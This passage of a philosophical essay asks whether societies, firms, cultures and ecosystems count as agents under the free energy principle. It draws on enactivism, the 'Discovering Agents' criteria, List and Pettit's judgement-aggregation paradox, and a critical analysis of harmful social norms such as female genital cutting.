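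The strong claim needs such a reason. An advocate could instead keep the strong claim by using the thin notion throughout. A society would then minimize free energy in its own right merely because its states track its surroundings, as a thermometer's do. An advocate who makes the "as if" reply therefore keeps the modelling claim but gives up any version of the strong claim that would distinguish a society from a thermometer.

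Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to a sharp division between instrumental and ontological interpretations and propose a continuum instead. Advocates could use this to argue that a model of a group may start as a convenient fiction and become more credible as a description of something real as it passes harder tests.

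### Three tests

Three tests seem reasonable for any claim that a group minimizes free energy. The claim should rule out some behaviour. It should predict the group's new behaviour better, or more simply, than a model of its members does. And it should predict what will happen when someone intervenes.

A model can forbid an outcome to a degree by giving it a low probability. Suppose a government could respond to a drought in ten ways. A model that gives each response a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30 nats whatever happens. A model that gives one response a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally has a surprise of 0.11 nats if that response occurs and 4.50 if it doesn't. The second model has the lower average surprise if it is right more than half the time. Specific predictions therefore score better than vague ones on the theory's own measure, as long as they are usually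 right.

Interventions matter because a model can fit past records and still be wrong about the effects of a change. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), the flexible definition of Friston blankets obscures the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose a toy shop advertises mainly before Christmas, when sales are high anyway, and the advertisements have no effect. Sales might be high in 65% of the months with advertising and 22% of the months without. If the owner instead picked the months for advertising at random, sales would be high in only 35% of them. A Markov blanket is a pattern of statistical independence, so finding one in the shop's records would not be enough to predict the 35% figure.

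An observer who records the position of a pendulum in a draughty room for a day might find that it is usually near the vertical and conclude that other positions are surprising for it. This model rules out large swings to some extent, but it only summarizes the effects of gravity, friction and draughts. If a fan then pushes the pendulum sideways with a tenth of the force of its weight, mechanics predicts that it will settle at an angle of 5.7 degrees, while the observer's model predicts a return to the vertical. Even if the observer adds the fan to the model, the correct angle still comes from the mechanics. The pendulum also has no members in the relevant sense, so there is no model of the members for a group-level model to improve on.

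A traffic jam is a more interesting case because it can move backwards while every car in it moves forwards. Traffic engineers can calculate the speed of each end by dividing the difference in flow across it by the difference in density. Suppose a jam contains 100 cars per kilometre, all moving at 5 km/h, and 1,800 cars an hour leave the front and speed up to 100 km/h. Cars reaching the back are also travelling at 100 km/h.

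| Cars arriving per hour | Back of the jam moves backwards at | Front moves backwards at | Length of the jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.8 km/h | 15.9 km/h | Grows by 2.9 km an hour |
| 1,500 | 11.8 km/h | 15.9 km/h | Shrinks by 4.1 km an hour |

This model passes all three tests. It rules out the jam growing when only 1,500 cars an hour arrive, it is far simpler than a model of every driver, and it predicts what will happen if traffic lights hold cars back on the slip roads. It also doesn't use beliefs or free energy. Describing the growing jam as maintaining itself and the shrinking jam as ceasing to exist wouldn't change any number in the table. A free-energy model of a group therefore competes with both models of the members and simpler models of the group.

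Expected free energy makes a more distinctive prediction about firms. In standard decision theory, a firm should pay for information only if the information could change a later decision. Expected free energy also penalizes ambiguity, even when no decision depends on it.

Suppose a clothing firm must choose between two towns for a new shop, with a lease it can't break. The shop has the same prospects in both towns. In the first town, 99% of the monthly figures will correctly show whether the shop is doing well, compared with 70% in the second. If the figures can't affect any later decision, a firm that cares only about profit should be indifferent. A firm that minimizes expected free energy should prefer the first town, which scores 0.55 nats lower on that measure. Under de Vries's rule for turning these scores into probabilities, it would choose that town about 64% of the time. A researcher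 would need roughly a hundred comparable decisions to distinguish this preference reliably from indifference.

Even a clear preference for the first town might belong to the managers, who may like to know how they are doing. The researcher would also have to fit a model of the managers and check which model better predicts new decisions. It would also help to observe whether the preference persists when the managers leave but the firm's procedures stay the same. If it does, that favours a model of the firm. This could happen, since in Waade and colleagues' simulations a new rule for counting votes made the groups more decisive without any change in the members.

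The 2018 proposal to study a scientific discipline through citations and other publication data offers another possible test, but showing that the discipline's prediction errors fall over time would not be enough. Suppose a field makes 60 predictions about easy questions, with an error rate of 10%, and 40 about hard questions, with an error rate of 50%. Its overall error rate is 26%. If everyone stops working on the hard questions, the rate falls to 10% although nobody has learned anything. An advocate could call this active inference, because the field has changed what it observes. If the scientists had improved their theories instead, the advocate could call that perception. To make the study a real test, the researchers would have to say in advance which of the two they expected.

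They would also need a rival model in which individual scientists learn from one another and choose their own topics. An intervention could help distinguish the two models, for example if the leading journals began requiring authors to register their predictions before collecting data. The model of the discipline would pass if it predicted the effect on the field's errors more accurately than the model of individual scientists did.

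### Culture without a group minimizer

Rival theories of culture already make predictions about whole populations without treating the population as something that makes inferences. In theories of cultural evolution, ideas and habits spread because people copy some things, and some people, more than others. Suppose 60% of the adults in a region greet each other with a kiss, and each young person copies the majority of three randomly chosen adults. The share rises to 65% after one generation and 97% after five. If each young person copied only one random adult, it would stay at about 60%.

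This model rules out many outcomes, since a custom that more than half the adults follow should spread and a less common one should decline. It also predicts that if a health campaign brought the share of kissers down to 45%, the custom would keep declining after the campaign ended, whereas at 55% it would recover. The young people copy a majority, but the population as a whole doesn't prefer either greeting.

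Bayesian theories of culture don't need a group minimizer either. Suppose each generation learns one of two grammatical rules, and each learner hears a single sentence from someone in the previous generation. Learners initially give the first rule a probability of 0.7, a sentence points to the speaker's rule 90% of the time, and each learner adopts a rule with the probability given by Bayes' theorem. If everyone starts with the second rule, 28% of the next generation will have the first. After ten generations the share is about 70%, matching the learners' initial probability. The language has come to reflect the learners' shared expectation, even though only individual learners make inferences in the model.

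*Thinking through other minds* is close to this second approach, because it explains culture through what individuals infer about one another's expectations. Its advocates can add attention, action and the physical environment to the simple model of learning and test whether the additions improve the model's predictions.

Theories of cultural evolution can also include group-level processes. If villages with a rule for sharing water survive droughts more often than villages without one, the rule will become more common, even if nobody understands why it helps. The villages differ in how long they last and how often others imitate them, which is enough for selection. A model in which each village infers the risk of drought would be worth the extra assumption if it used rainfall records to predict when a village would change its rule, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a model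 of copying and survival.

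## What more an agent needs

Suppose a free-energy model of a village predicted changes in its water-sharing rule better than any rival model. That would be good evidence for the modelling claim, but the village might still not be an agent. To conclude that it is one, the argument for group agents relies on its fourth premise, that whatever minimizes free energy is an agent.

### Two clocks on a beam

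In 1665 the physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that the pendulums of two clocks hanging from the same beam came to swing in opposite directions. When he disturbed them, they returned to this pattern within about half an hour. The clocks affect each other only through tiny movements of the beam, so a modeller can treat the beam as roughly a Markov blanket, with one pendulum inside and the other outside. The inside pendulum's position is then a reliable guide to the outside one's, and the return to the pattern looks like a reduction in surprise.

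If the fourth premise is true, the clock is an agent. But Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer point out in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) that the coupling between the clocks explains the pattern more simply than any inference inside them would.

An advocate could accept the result. In the doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) calls this option "mathematically-motivated animism" and says the alternative is to treat talk of intentions as a useful fiction. The animist can call a society an agent, but only in a sense that also applies to clocks, and people who ask whether societies are agents want to know more than that.

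Philosophers and scientists have proposed several stronger conditions for agency, all of which exclude the clocks. A system can have a Markov blanket without meeting any of them, so under these conditions, having a Markov blanket is not enough to make a group an agent.

### Planning

Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference, and call it adaptive only when a system compares the free energy it expects under different courses of action. On this view, an agent needs a model of what would happen if it acted differently. A pendulum has no such model. A cell would qualify if its chemistry actually compared swimming with drifting, and it kept swimming because drifting would leave it in water with fewer nutrients.

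That proviso is hard to check from outside, because a system can behave as if it were planning when it isn't. For example, the simulated fish school that Heins studied looks, under some conditions, as if it plans one step ahead. Better evidence of planning would be that the rejected options affected the choice. If a port authority estimates the cost of two sites and builds on the cheaper one, we can ask whether it would have built on the other site had the estimate for that site been lower.

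Nave argues that even real planning isn't enough to make something an agent. Her example is the control centre near Reading that keeps Britain's main power lines at 400 kilovolts. It uses AI to forecast demand and can order power stations to start up before demand arrives. She sees no reason in principle why it couldn't become fully automatic. But in her view it still wouldn't be an agent, because a steady voltage matters to the people who use the electricity, not to the control centre.

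A defender could reply that Nave has changed the question from whether a system chooses its actions to whether anything is at stake for it. A group might meet only one of these conditions.

### Making and maintaining oneself

Nave works in the enactive tradition, which begins with what organisms do to stay alive. The tradition's central idea is autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer explain that an autopoietic system meets two conditions. The first is self-production, which means that the system's processes continually regenerate the network that produces them. The second is self-distinction, which means that the network marks itself off from its surroundings.

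Operational closure extends the idea beyond chemistry. In an operationally closed system, every process depends on at least one other process in the system and helps make at least one other possible. Enactivists add that the processes are precarious, meaning they would run down without one another.

Some advocates of the free energy principle describe the Markov blanket as a statistical version of operational closure. Di Paolo and his co-authors reply that the two ideas have no straightforward relation. A modeller assumes a blanket, whereas a cell has to make and keep repairing its membrane. Something can also last without producing itself. A crystal growing in a solution organizes itself and then lasts a long time, but nothing in it regenerates the processes that formed it.

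An organism can also remain operationally closed when the outside affects its inside directly. Radiation and gravity act on a cell's interior without passing through anything like a sensory state. Many of the processes that keep an organism distinct also take place deep inside it. A fever, for example, is a response to bacteria that have already entered the body.

The enactive account could help someone who thinks firms are agents. A private letter from an employee to a customer breaks a firm's Markov blanket, its statistical boundary, but on the enactive account this does not undermine the firm's agency as long as its activities continue to sustain one another. The firm would no longer need a statistical boundary, but the argument for group agents would need a new first premise.

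Di Paolo and colleagues also object to the assumption of a steady state in the usual derivation of the principle. They define adaptivity as a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment to avoid heading towards breakdown. This regulation often changes what the system can do. Someone who learns to drive, for instance, gains new possibilities instead of only revisiting old states in the usual proportions.

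One reply is that such changes are switches between short-lived regimes within one lifelong steady state. This would imply that all our activities are statistically routine, so the reply can't account for learning something new. This objection is weaker against the path-based versions of the free energy principle, but the point about self-production applies to them too.

Nave agrees with much of this criticism but thinks operational closure is too broad. Rain feeds rivers, which feed the sea, and water evaporating from the sea produces rain, yet nobody now thinks the water cycle has purposes. The power control centre likewise needs the electricity it helps to supply.

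She therefore prefers closure of constraints, also called organizational closure, an idea from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up, as a pipe channels water. In an organism, the flows also rebuild the structures that channel them. A bacterium's enzymes and membranes direct its chemistry, and that chemistry replaces them. The control centre's wires and chips would survive a power cut, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. In her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave criticizes the idea that a living system survives by consistently keeping to the same most likely pattern of activity.

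The contrast with machines is less sharp than Nave's example suggests. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then revive, much as a control centre can restart after a long power cut. Nave could answer that a spore depends on structures built by an active bacterium and will eventually decay. But a control centre's wires decay too, so the remaining difference is who does the repairs.

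Ramstead gives the enactivists a more general reply in *The Physics of Survival*, a collection of interviews. He says that minimizing free energy under a generative model is equivalent to maximizing entropy under a set of constraints. If so, the free energy principle may already cover what enactivists mean by constraint closure.

However, "constraint" means something different in this mathematics. Suppose we know only that a die's average roll is 4.5. The highest-entropy distribution with this average gives a six a probability of 0.35. The constraint is the average, and we can't work out from it what made the die uneven or whether it will stay that way. Nave's constraints are physical structures, which she claims a living system has to keep rebuilding.

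*A Matter of Time* accepts Markov blankets only as redescriptions. As a compromise, it grounds agency in organizational closure together with measurement and control.

Self-production is a plausible condition for being alive, but its connection with agency is harder to establish. A hospital's ethics committee doesn't rebuild its members, yet it does far more of what we ordinarily call deciding than an oak, which rebuilds itself continually. Anyone who denies that groups are agents because they don't produce themselves needs to explain why deciding requires self-production.

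### Minds made of other minds

Most supposed group agents have members who are already agents. Sims (2020), in *How to count biological minds*, asks how two organisms with minds could form a third mind without losing their own. His example is the partnership between the Hawaiian bobtail squid and a luminous bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*.

The squid hunts at night in shallow water, where predators below could see its dark outline against the moonlight. It draws the bacteria into its light organ, feeds them and kills their competitors. When the bacteria are crowded enough, they detect a high concentration of a chemical they all release, and they begin to glow, which hides the squid's outline. At dawn the squid expels up to 95% of the bacteria, and the rest multiply during the day. Recovering from 5% takes 4.3 doublings, about one every three hours over a twelve-hour day.

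Sims distinguishes this partnership from a spider's use of its web. The spider relies on the web to catch flies, but the web makes no predictions about the spider, so the integration goes one way. In reciprocal integration, each partner has a generative model and uses the other to bring about what it expects. According to Sims, the squid and the bacteria might both expect low oxygen in the light organ and act to produce it.

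Together, the squid and bacteria produce controlled light, which neither can do alone in the wild. Sims takes this as evidence that the pair engages in adaptive active inference as a unit. He thinks having a mind is a matter of degree, so in his view the pair has more of a mind at night than just after the squid has expelled the bacteria. If he is right, a society could be an agent without making its citizens any less agents themselves.

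But cooperation often produces new abilities. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and we don't conclude that they form a third mind. The squid also seems to do much of the controlling, since it can dim the light by moving its ink sac or withholding oxygen from the bacteria. A simpler explanation is therefore that the squid uses the bacteria as a light source.

Sims also assumes that the free energy of a whole is the sum of the free energies of its parts, which isn't true in general, as the example of the two matching coins showed. For simplicity, he treats the bacterial colony, which may have a billion members, as a single individual. That's reasonable in a study of partnership between two species, but someone who treated a society this way while arguing that it is a single agent would be assuming what they have to prove.

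### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if an intervention changed how its actions affect the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. We can compare what happens if an experimenter changes the cheese or the ice and gives the mouse time to learn about the change.

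| Situation | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Chance of cheese if it heads right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch from right to left in both new situations. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by arranging things so that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an experimenter who runs enough experiments of this kind will correctly identify a system's decisions and goals.

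A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Huygens's clocks also fail, because how a pendulum responds to the beam doesn't depend on the effects of its swings.

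This definition suits groups well, because it doesn't require a Markov blanket, a metabolism or any particular internal mechanism. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which variables the researcher includes. One of the paper's examples is a learning program with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how good they will be. A detailed description yields two agents with different goals, and a coarser one yields a single agent. A firm might similarly come out as several managers or as one agent, depending on the level of detail.

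The procedure also tends to merge agents who share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model of a person and a robot with the same goal, all the decisions appeared to belong to one agent. They treat this as an error to correct in future work. Until someone corrects it, two bakers who care only about their shop's profits could look like a group agent just because they cooperate well.

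### When a group's judgement differs from its members'

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents. They require such a group to have goals, representations of the world, and the ability to act on both. They use a paradox about voting to answer the objection that a group's representations only summarize what its members think.

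Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, the builder owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

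Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This need not be rare. If every judge were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, and all these judgments were independent, it would happen in 9.4% of cases with three judges and close to 25% with very large panels.

Any voting rule that removes the problem has some other drawback. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can treat all judges alike, treat all questions alike, accept any combination of consistent opinions, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

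One solution is to stop treating all questions alike. The court could vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them. The builder would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't.

On another panel, the first judge might again answer yes to everything, while the other two accept that there was a contract but deny that the builder broke it. The votes on damages would again be one in favour and two against, but this court would find that the builder kept to the contract and owed nothing. So nobody could work out the court's verdict just from knowing what each judge thought about damages.

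List and Pettit accept that the verdict still depends on what the judges think about the premises. But they argue that a group that has to be consistent over many related questions must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. Its members then have to reason from the group's previous judgements as well as from their own opinions.

A sceptic could say that a spreadsheet can apply the court's rule, and that a spreadsheet with a surprising output isn't an agent. That's right, and it shows why List and Pettit need their other requirements. Disagreement with the members isn't necessary for agency either, since a lifeboat crew can act together without ever having a divided vote. The paradox is best understood as removing one objection to group agents. (List has since extended his account to artificial intelligence.)

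### Five cases

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of group. I use "culture" to mean a body of practices and "ecosystem" to mean anything from a pond to the biosphere.

| | Plans ahead | Rebuilds itself | Reciprocal integration of minds | Adapts its policy if its actions have new effects | Has judgements that can differ from its members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | No clear evidence | Yes | Possibly | Sometimes | In a limited sense |
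| Firm | Often | Partly | Often | Usually | Yes, with suitable procedures |
| State | Often | Partly | Partly | Often, but slowly | Yes, with suitable procedures |
| Culture | No | No | Does not apply | Only through the people who practise it | No |
| Ecosystem | No | Partly | In some partnerships within it | No clear evidence | No |

An ant colony best meets the requirement of self-production. Its workers feed the young and repair the nest, and the young become the next workers. A worker separated from the colony usually dies early. If ants have minds, the colony may also meet Sims's condition, since its members depend on one another for nearly everything they do.

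Ant colonies have a mixed record of adapting. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge to their food with one long branch and one short branch. Ants leave a scent that others follow. Trips over the short branch were quicker, so its scent built up faster and most colonies came to use it. But when the researchers added the short branch only after a trail had formed on the long one, the colonies generally kept to the long one.

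Colonies can also choose differently from individual ants. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011 that adding a third, unattractive nest site changed how single ants chose between two others, but didn't change how whole colonies chose. Unlike a court, though, a colony doesn't have to keep its judgements consistent across related questions. Scent trails and simple rules for recruiting other ants explain most of what a colony does, so there is no need to suppose that it compares possible futures.

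A firm is a stronger candidate, because anyone with access to its papers can check several of the conditions directly. In its forecasts and budgets, it compares the likely results of different plans. Kenton and colleagues also use a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit as an example of an agent. Suppose a product costs £4 to make, and the firm sells 100 − 10p units at a price of £p. Profit is highest at £7. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 100 − 12.5p units, the best price falls to £6. The firm passes the test if it finds this out and cuts its price, but not if it charges £7 because it always has.

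The firm only partly produces itself. Its income pays for the staff and repairs it needs to keep earning, so its activities sustain one another. But if it goes bankrupt, the warehouse remains standing and the employees find other jobs. An enactivist who requires only operational closure could perhaps accept a firm as autonomous, but Nave probably couldn't.

Firms also differ in how far their plans are their own. If one owner makes every decision in a shop, the shop's plans are the owner's. A company has a much better claim to plans of its own if its board votes on the premises behind each decision, keeps to its earlier decisions and continues the same policy after several directors leave, though none of this evidence involves free energy.

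States resemble large firms in most of these respects. Taxes pay the officials who collect them, and courts and parliaments can reach conclusions that most of their members reject. States can also change policy when their actions start to have different effects. In 1917, the British Admiralty began sending merchant ships across the Atlantic in convoys after German submarines had made it far more dangerous for them to sail alone. It did so only after months of heavy losses and much internal resistance, and states typically adapt this slowly. States are less integrated than the squid's partnership, since many citizens have little to do with the state and some actively work against it.

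However, a state is an organization within a society. The Admiralty's decision is evidence that the British state could act, but British society also included smugglers, pacifists and people who had never heard of the convoys. The argument for group agents was supposed to apply to whole societies, but the best evidence so far concerns the organizations inside them.

### Is a culture a system at all?

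A culture can minimize free energy only if it has states that could do so. A culture, as a body of practices, includes how to greet a stranger, when to plant beans and which jokes are rude. The people who carry out these practices have states, as do the tools and places involved, but it is less clear that the practices have states of their own. For example, a recipe can become popular or be forgotten, but it can't detect that the soup is burning, as a cook can.

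Only something that receives observations and holds beliefs can have free energy. A culture seems to fit better as part of the generative model. If everyone in a village grows up expecting guests to bring food, that expectation belongs in each villager's model and affects what surprises them and what they do. The culture would then help determine how much free energy the villagers have, without having any itself.

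The same practice can also be part of the models of groups that have little else in common. Two countries at war may both play chess, so if chess were an agent, or part of one, it would be hard to assign it to either country. A practice can also outlast a group, as Latin outlived the Roman state by many centuries.

An advocate could define a culture more broadly, as a population together with its practices, buildings and tools. A culture in this sense has states, but it is the same thing as a society, so it is just as hard to find its boundary and show that it chooses its actions.

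A second reply is that a culture can adapt even if no individual understands why. Suppose a community soaks bitter cassava to remove the cyanide, and then switches to a harmless variety. If families who skip the soaking have more time for other work, and others copy them, the practice will eventually disappear. The practice and the copying might together count as an agent, by analogy with the thermostat and its designers.

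This is the best case for cultural agency under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it depends on how reliably a practice's effects influence whether people copy it. People also copy what is common or prestigious, so they may keep soaking cassava for generations even when it is harmless. When the practice does adapt, the learners and their choices are enough to explain the change, as they were in the models of cultural evolution.

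### Ecosystems and the biosphere

The boldest application to an ecosystem covers the whole planet. In *Future climates* (2020), Sergio Rubin, Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston use the free energy principle to formalize the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps keep the Earth habitable. They treat the metabolic rates of living things as internal states and solar radiation at the Earth's surface as the external state. The sensory states are ocean-driven changes in global temperature, and the active states are the greenhouse effect and the reflection of sunlight.

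As a candidate for a single agent, the biosphere has one advantage over a society. Its outer limit is fairly clear, because the Earth exchanges very little matter with space. However, the proposal draws the biosphere's Markov blanket inside the climate system, where the separation is harder to defend because sunlight affects the metabolism of leaves immediately, without first warming the oceans.

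Even if the biosphere has a Markov blanket, that doesn't show that it plans or would change its policy if its actions had new effects. Feedback can keep a temperature steady without either ability. Life has sometimes made conditions much worse for itself. The oxygen that microbes began adding to the atmosphere more than two billion years ago was poisonous to many existing organisms and may have helped cause a severe ice age.

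Critics of the Gaia hypothesis, including Richard Dawkins, argue that natural selection could not have shaped the biosphere as it shapes an organism. Selection needs a population of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, and there is only one biosphere. Smaller ecosystems exist in large numbers but rarely reproduce as wholes. Within them, a hare that escapes a lynx leaves more offspring whether or not its escape benefits the forest.

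Selection is the main explanation of why a heart or a liver serves the animal it belongs to. Rubin and his co-authors could reply that the free energy principle doesn't require selection, but without selection we need some other reason to think that the parts of an ecosystem work towards a common end. A stable climate is not enough, since a planet without life can have one.

Selection on ecosystems is possible. In 2000, William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias grew plants in pots of soil, used the soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next set of pots, and repeated this many times. The soil communities changed in ways that affected plant growth. But the experimenters chose the pots and moved the soil, which nobody does in a meadow.

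## Harmful norms and conflict between a group and its members

Swenson, Wilson and Elias could tell whether their pots of soil were improving because they had decided beforehand that they wanted large plants. The free energy principle provides no such standard for judging whether a society is improving, and a society could minimize free energy for centuries and still be a miserable place for many of its members.

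### Preferred states and good states

In 2018, Ramstead and colleagues wrote that humans minimize more free energy, across scales of space and time, than any other species. This is not necessarily praise, because a preference in these models is only a state that a system tends or expects to occupy. A man who has slept badly for twenty years is usually awake at three in the morning. A model fitted to his nights would give that state a high probability, and being awake might count as one of his preferences even though he very much wants to be asleep.

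Colombo, in *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free energy principle*, traces the problem to the way active inference equates utility with the logarithm of an observation's probability. He asks whether this probability is how strongly someone believes the observation will occur, how often it occurs, or a physical tendency to produce it. A man with insomnia expects to be awake at night and usually is, but this doesn't make being awake good for him.

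### Colombo's dilemma

Colombo criticizes *Thinking through other minds*, the theory that people learn a culture by inferring what others expect. It describes culture as ensuring that people frequent "certain well-bounded and highly valuable states". Colombo objects that communities also reliably frequent terrible states, citing norms of revenge, binge drinking, open defecation and female genital cutting, all of which make behaviour more predictable where they prevail.

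If the theory has to follow the free energy principle, and the principle equates probable states with adaptive ones, the theory can explain only norms that benefit people. Dropping that assumption would let it cover harmful norms too, but then minimizing free energy in society may not be the same as maximizing expected utility. Colombo thinks the theory's insight that norms reduce uncertainty would still be useful without the principle.

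He also argues that the theory blurs the difference between what people believe others do and what they believe others expect of them, which matters to anyone trying to change a norm. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm because they believe that enough others follow it, believe that enough others expect them to, and prefer to conform when both are true. A campaign announcing that nine in ten families follow a harmful custom may strengthen the first belief and so the custom, while one revealing how many neighbours privately oppose it may weaken the second belief.

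*TTOM in action* reports ongoing work on how to add affective valence, meaning how good or bad a state feels, to the theory. That would distinguish what the sleepless man expects from what he wants. It would help less with norms that people have learned to feel proud of.

### A custom that has lasted two thousand years

Colombo anticipates the reply that harmful norms might reduce uncertainty in the long run. A community might try out norms of low value, even though this increases uncertainty in the short term, because doing so widens its repertoire and helps it find better norms later.

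He objects that this assumes cultural progress. Rising incomes and life expectancy fit the assumption, but he points out that environmentally harmful norms also sustain climate change.

Female genital cutting is hard for the reply to explain. It has no health benefits and can cause severe bleeding, infection and complications in childbirth. A Greek papyrus from 163 BC mentions it as an Egyptian custom, and in a 2015 survey 87% of Egyptian women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it. The reply describes an experiment that raises uncertainty at first and that the community later learns from. This custom lowers uncertainty at first, because families know what to expect from one another, and two thousand years seems too long a delay before the community learns from it.

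The rate among Egyptian girls aged 15 to 17 fell from 74% in 2008 to 61% in 2014, but Egypt banned the practice in 2008 after years of campaigning against it, so the decline doesn't show that following the norm taught anyone to abandon it. The reply is also compatible with any norm if it sets no limit on how long the learning may take.

A better explanation, which is compatible with active inference, comes from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who argued in 1996 that families continue the practice because they believe their daughters could not otherwise marry. Suppose a family prefers a married, uninjured daughter to a married, injured one by 20 to 1, and to an unmarried one by 150 to 1. Taking natural logarithms of these ratios gives a loss of 3.0 nats for the injury and 5.0 for failure to marry. If the chance that an uncut daughter can't marry equals the share of other families who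 still follow the custom, the expected loss from refusing is 5.0 nats times that share.

| Other families who follow the custom | Expected cost of following it | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| None | 3.0 | 0 |

At 87%, each family does best by its own standards if it complies, yet every family would be better off if they all stopped. Mackie compared the practice with foot-binding in China, which ended within about a generation once parents formed associations and pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The table simplifies the real pattern. In 2015 Charles Efferson and colleagues reported that rates of cutting in 45 Sudanese communities varied smoothly, whereas a single threshold would push each community towards cutting all girls or none. Families probably differ in how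 they weigh the drawbacks.

This explanation weakens the first half of Colombo's dilemma. Following a norm can be each person's best option, given what the others do, even if the norm benefits nobody. Minimizing expected free energy can still coincide with maximizing expected utility for each family, but the two diverge for the community if its utility means how well its members fare.

The example is a bigger problem for the strong claim. If Egyptian society minimized free energy as a single agent, and its preferences were the states it tends to occupy, then it would have preferred to injure its girls for two thousand years. An advocate can accept this as a description, but it gives no reason to think the society was doing well.

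### A predictable order and the people in it

Average surprise can be equally low whether a community follows a harmful custom or has abandoned it. Someone who knows what share of families follow the custom has an average surprise of 0.20 nats about the next family, whether that share is 95% or 5%. The average rises to 0.69 nats when the community is evenly divided, so a community that cared only about predictability would have a reason to avoid either adopting or abandoning the custom.

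A social arrangement can also suit the group while burdening the same few members every time. Suppose a hospital needs ten of its 100 porters to work nights each week. If a manager draws the names at random, each porter assigns a probability of 0.1 to working nights, and the expected surprise, summed over all 100 porters, is 32.5 nats a week. If the same ten always work nights, every porter knows their shift in advance and the total is zero.

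We can instead measure surprise against what the porters prefer. If each porter gives days a probability of 0.9 and nights 0.1, a night shift has a surprise of 2.30 nats and a day shift 0.11. The total is again 32.5 nats a week, this time under both systems, but with the fixed rota the same ten people account for 23.0 of it every week. The fixed rota scores better on predictability, and the two systems score the same on total surprise relative to preferences. Neither measure shows that ten people never get a day shift under the fixed rota.

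Those ten could lower their own surprise by no longer hoping for one. Modellers usually hold preferences fixed, but people's preferences change. The economist Amartya Sen warned that deprived people often adjust their desires to what seems possible. A low free energy in the tenth year might therefore mean either that the night porters are content or that they have given up.

### Cells and citizens

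Advocates often argue from cells in a body to people in a society. The single-agent view works well for multicellular organisms because the organism strongly restricts what each cell can do. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, existing accounts of active inference at many scales describe this control from above but do not yet specify how it would work in human groups. Cells stay in a tissue through fairly simple self-regulation, but people take part in a group by using what they have learned about one another and their culture, which also lets them evade the group's demands and pursue their own goals.

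The difference affects what we can infer from a model. In the simulation of eight cells, no cell can succeed at the group's expense because they all share a target shape. But an employee who leaves early to collect a child from school achieves something the firm may count as a loss.

Most cells in a body share nearly all their genes. A skin cell whose death benefits the body helps copies of its genes survive in egg or sperm cells, which is largely why evolution could produce cells that die in this way. Cancer develops when a line of cells starts to multiply regardless of the body's needs. Citizens have no comparable genetic stake in their country, and a nurse who also belongs to a choir and a school board may have conflicting commitments.

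People can also sometimes leave a group. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The Wall made the country's future workforce easier to predict. It also cut many links between East Germany and the outside, so by the theory's test the country became a more distinct thing, though many of its citizens would not have chosen to live in it.

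People's interests would still count morally even if their society were an agent with interests of its own. Fingers form in a human embryo partly because the cells between them die, and nobody thinks those cells have suffered an injustice. But a government that killed some of its citizens to improve society's structure would be committing an atrocity, however stable the result. An advocate may reply that the analogy between societies and organisms concerns only mathematical structure, which is a reasonable defence as long as nobody uses the analogy to argue that members should serve the group.

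### Power as control over attention

The marriage example needed nobody in charge, but some harmful arrangements last because powerful people benefit from them. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) describes social power as a capacity to direct other people's attention and thereby shape what they believe and do. It works through scripts, which are shared patterns for how to behave in a situation. People may follow a script with some awareness of its implications. They may also follow one that doesn't reduce their own uncertainty in the long run, which Albarracin and her co-authors call coercive domination. They think today's dominant strategies "minimize uncertainty for the very few".

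The published version of *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* includes a formula for the effect of a social cue on someone's choice of plan:

P(plan | cue) ∝ exp(−G(plan) + ln P(cue | plan))

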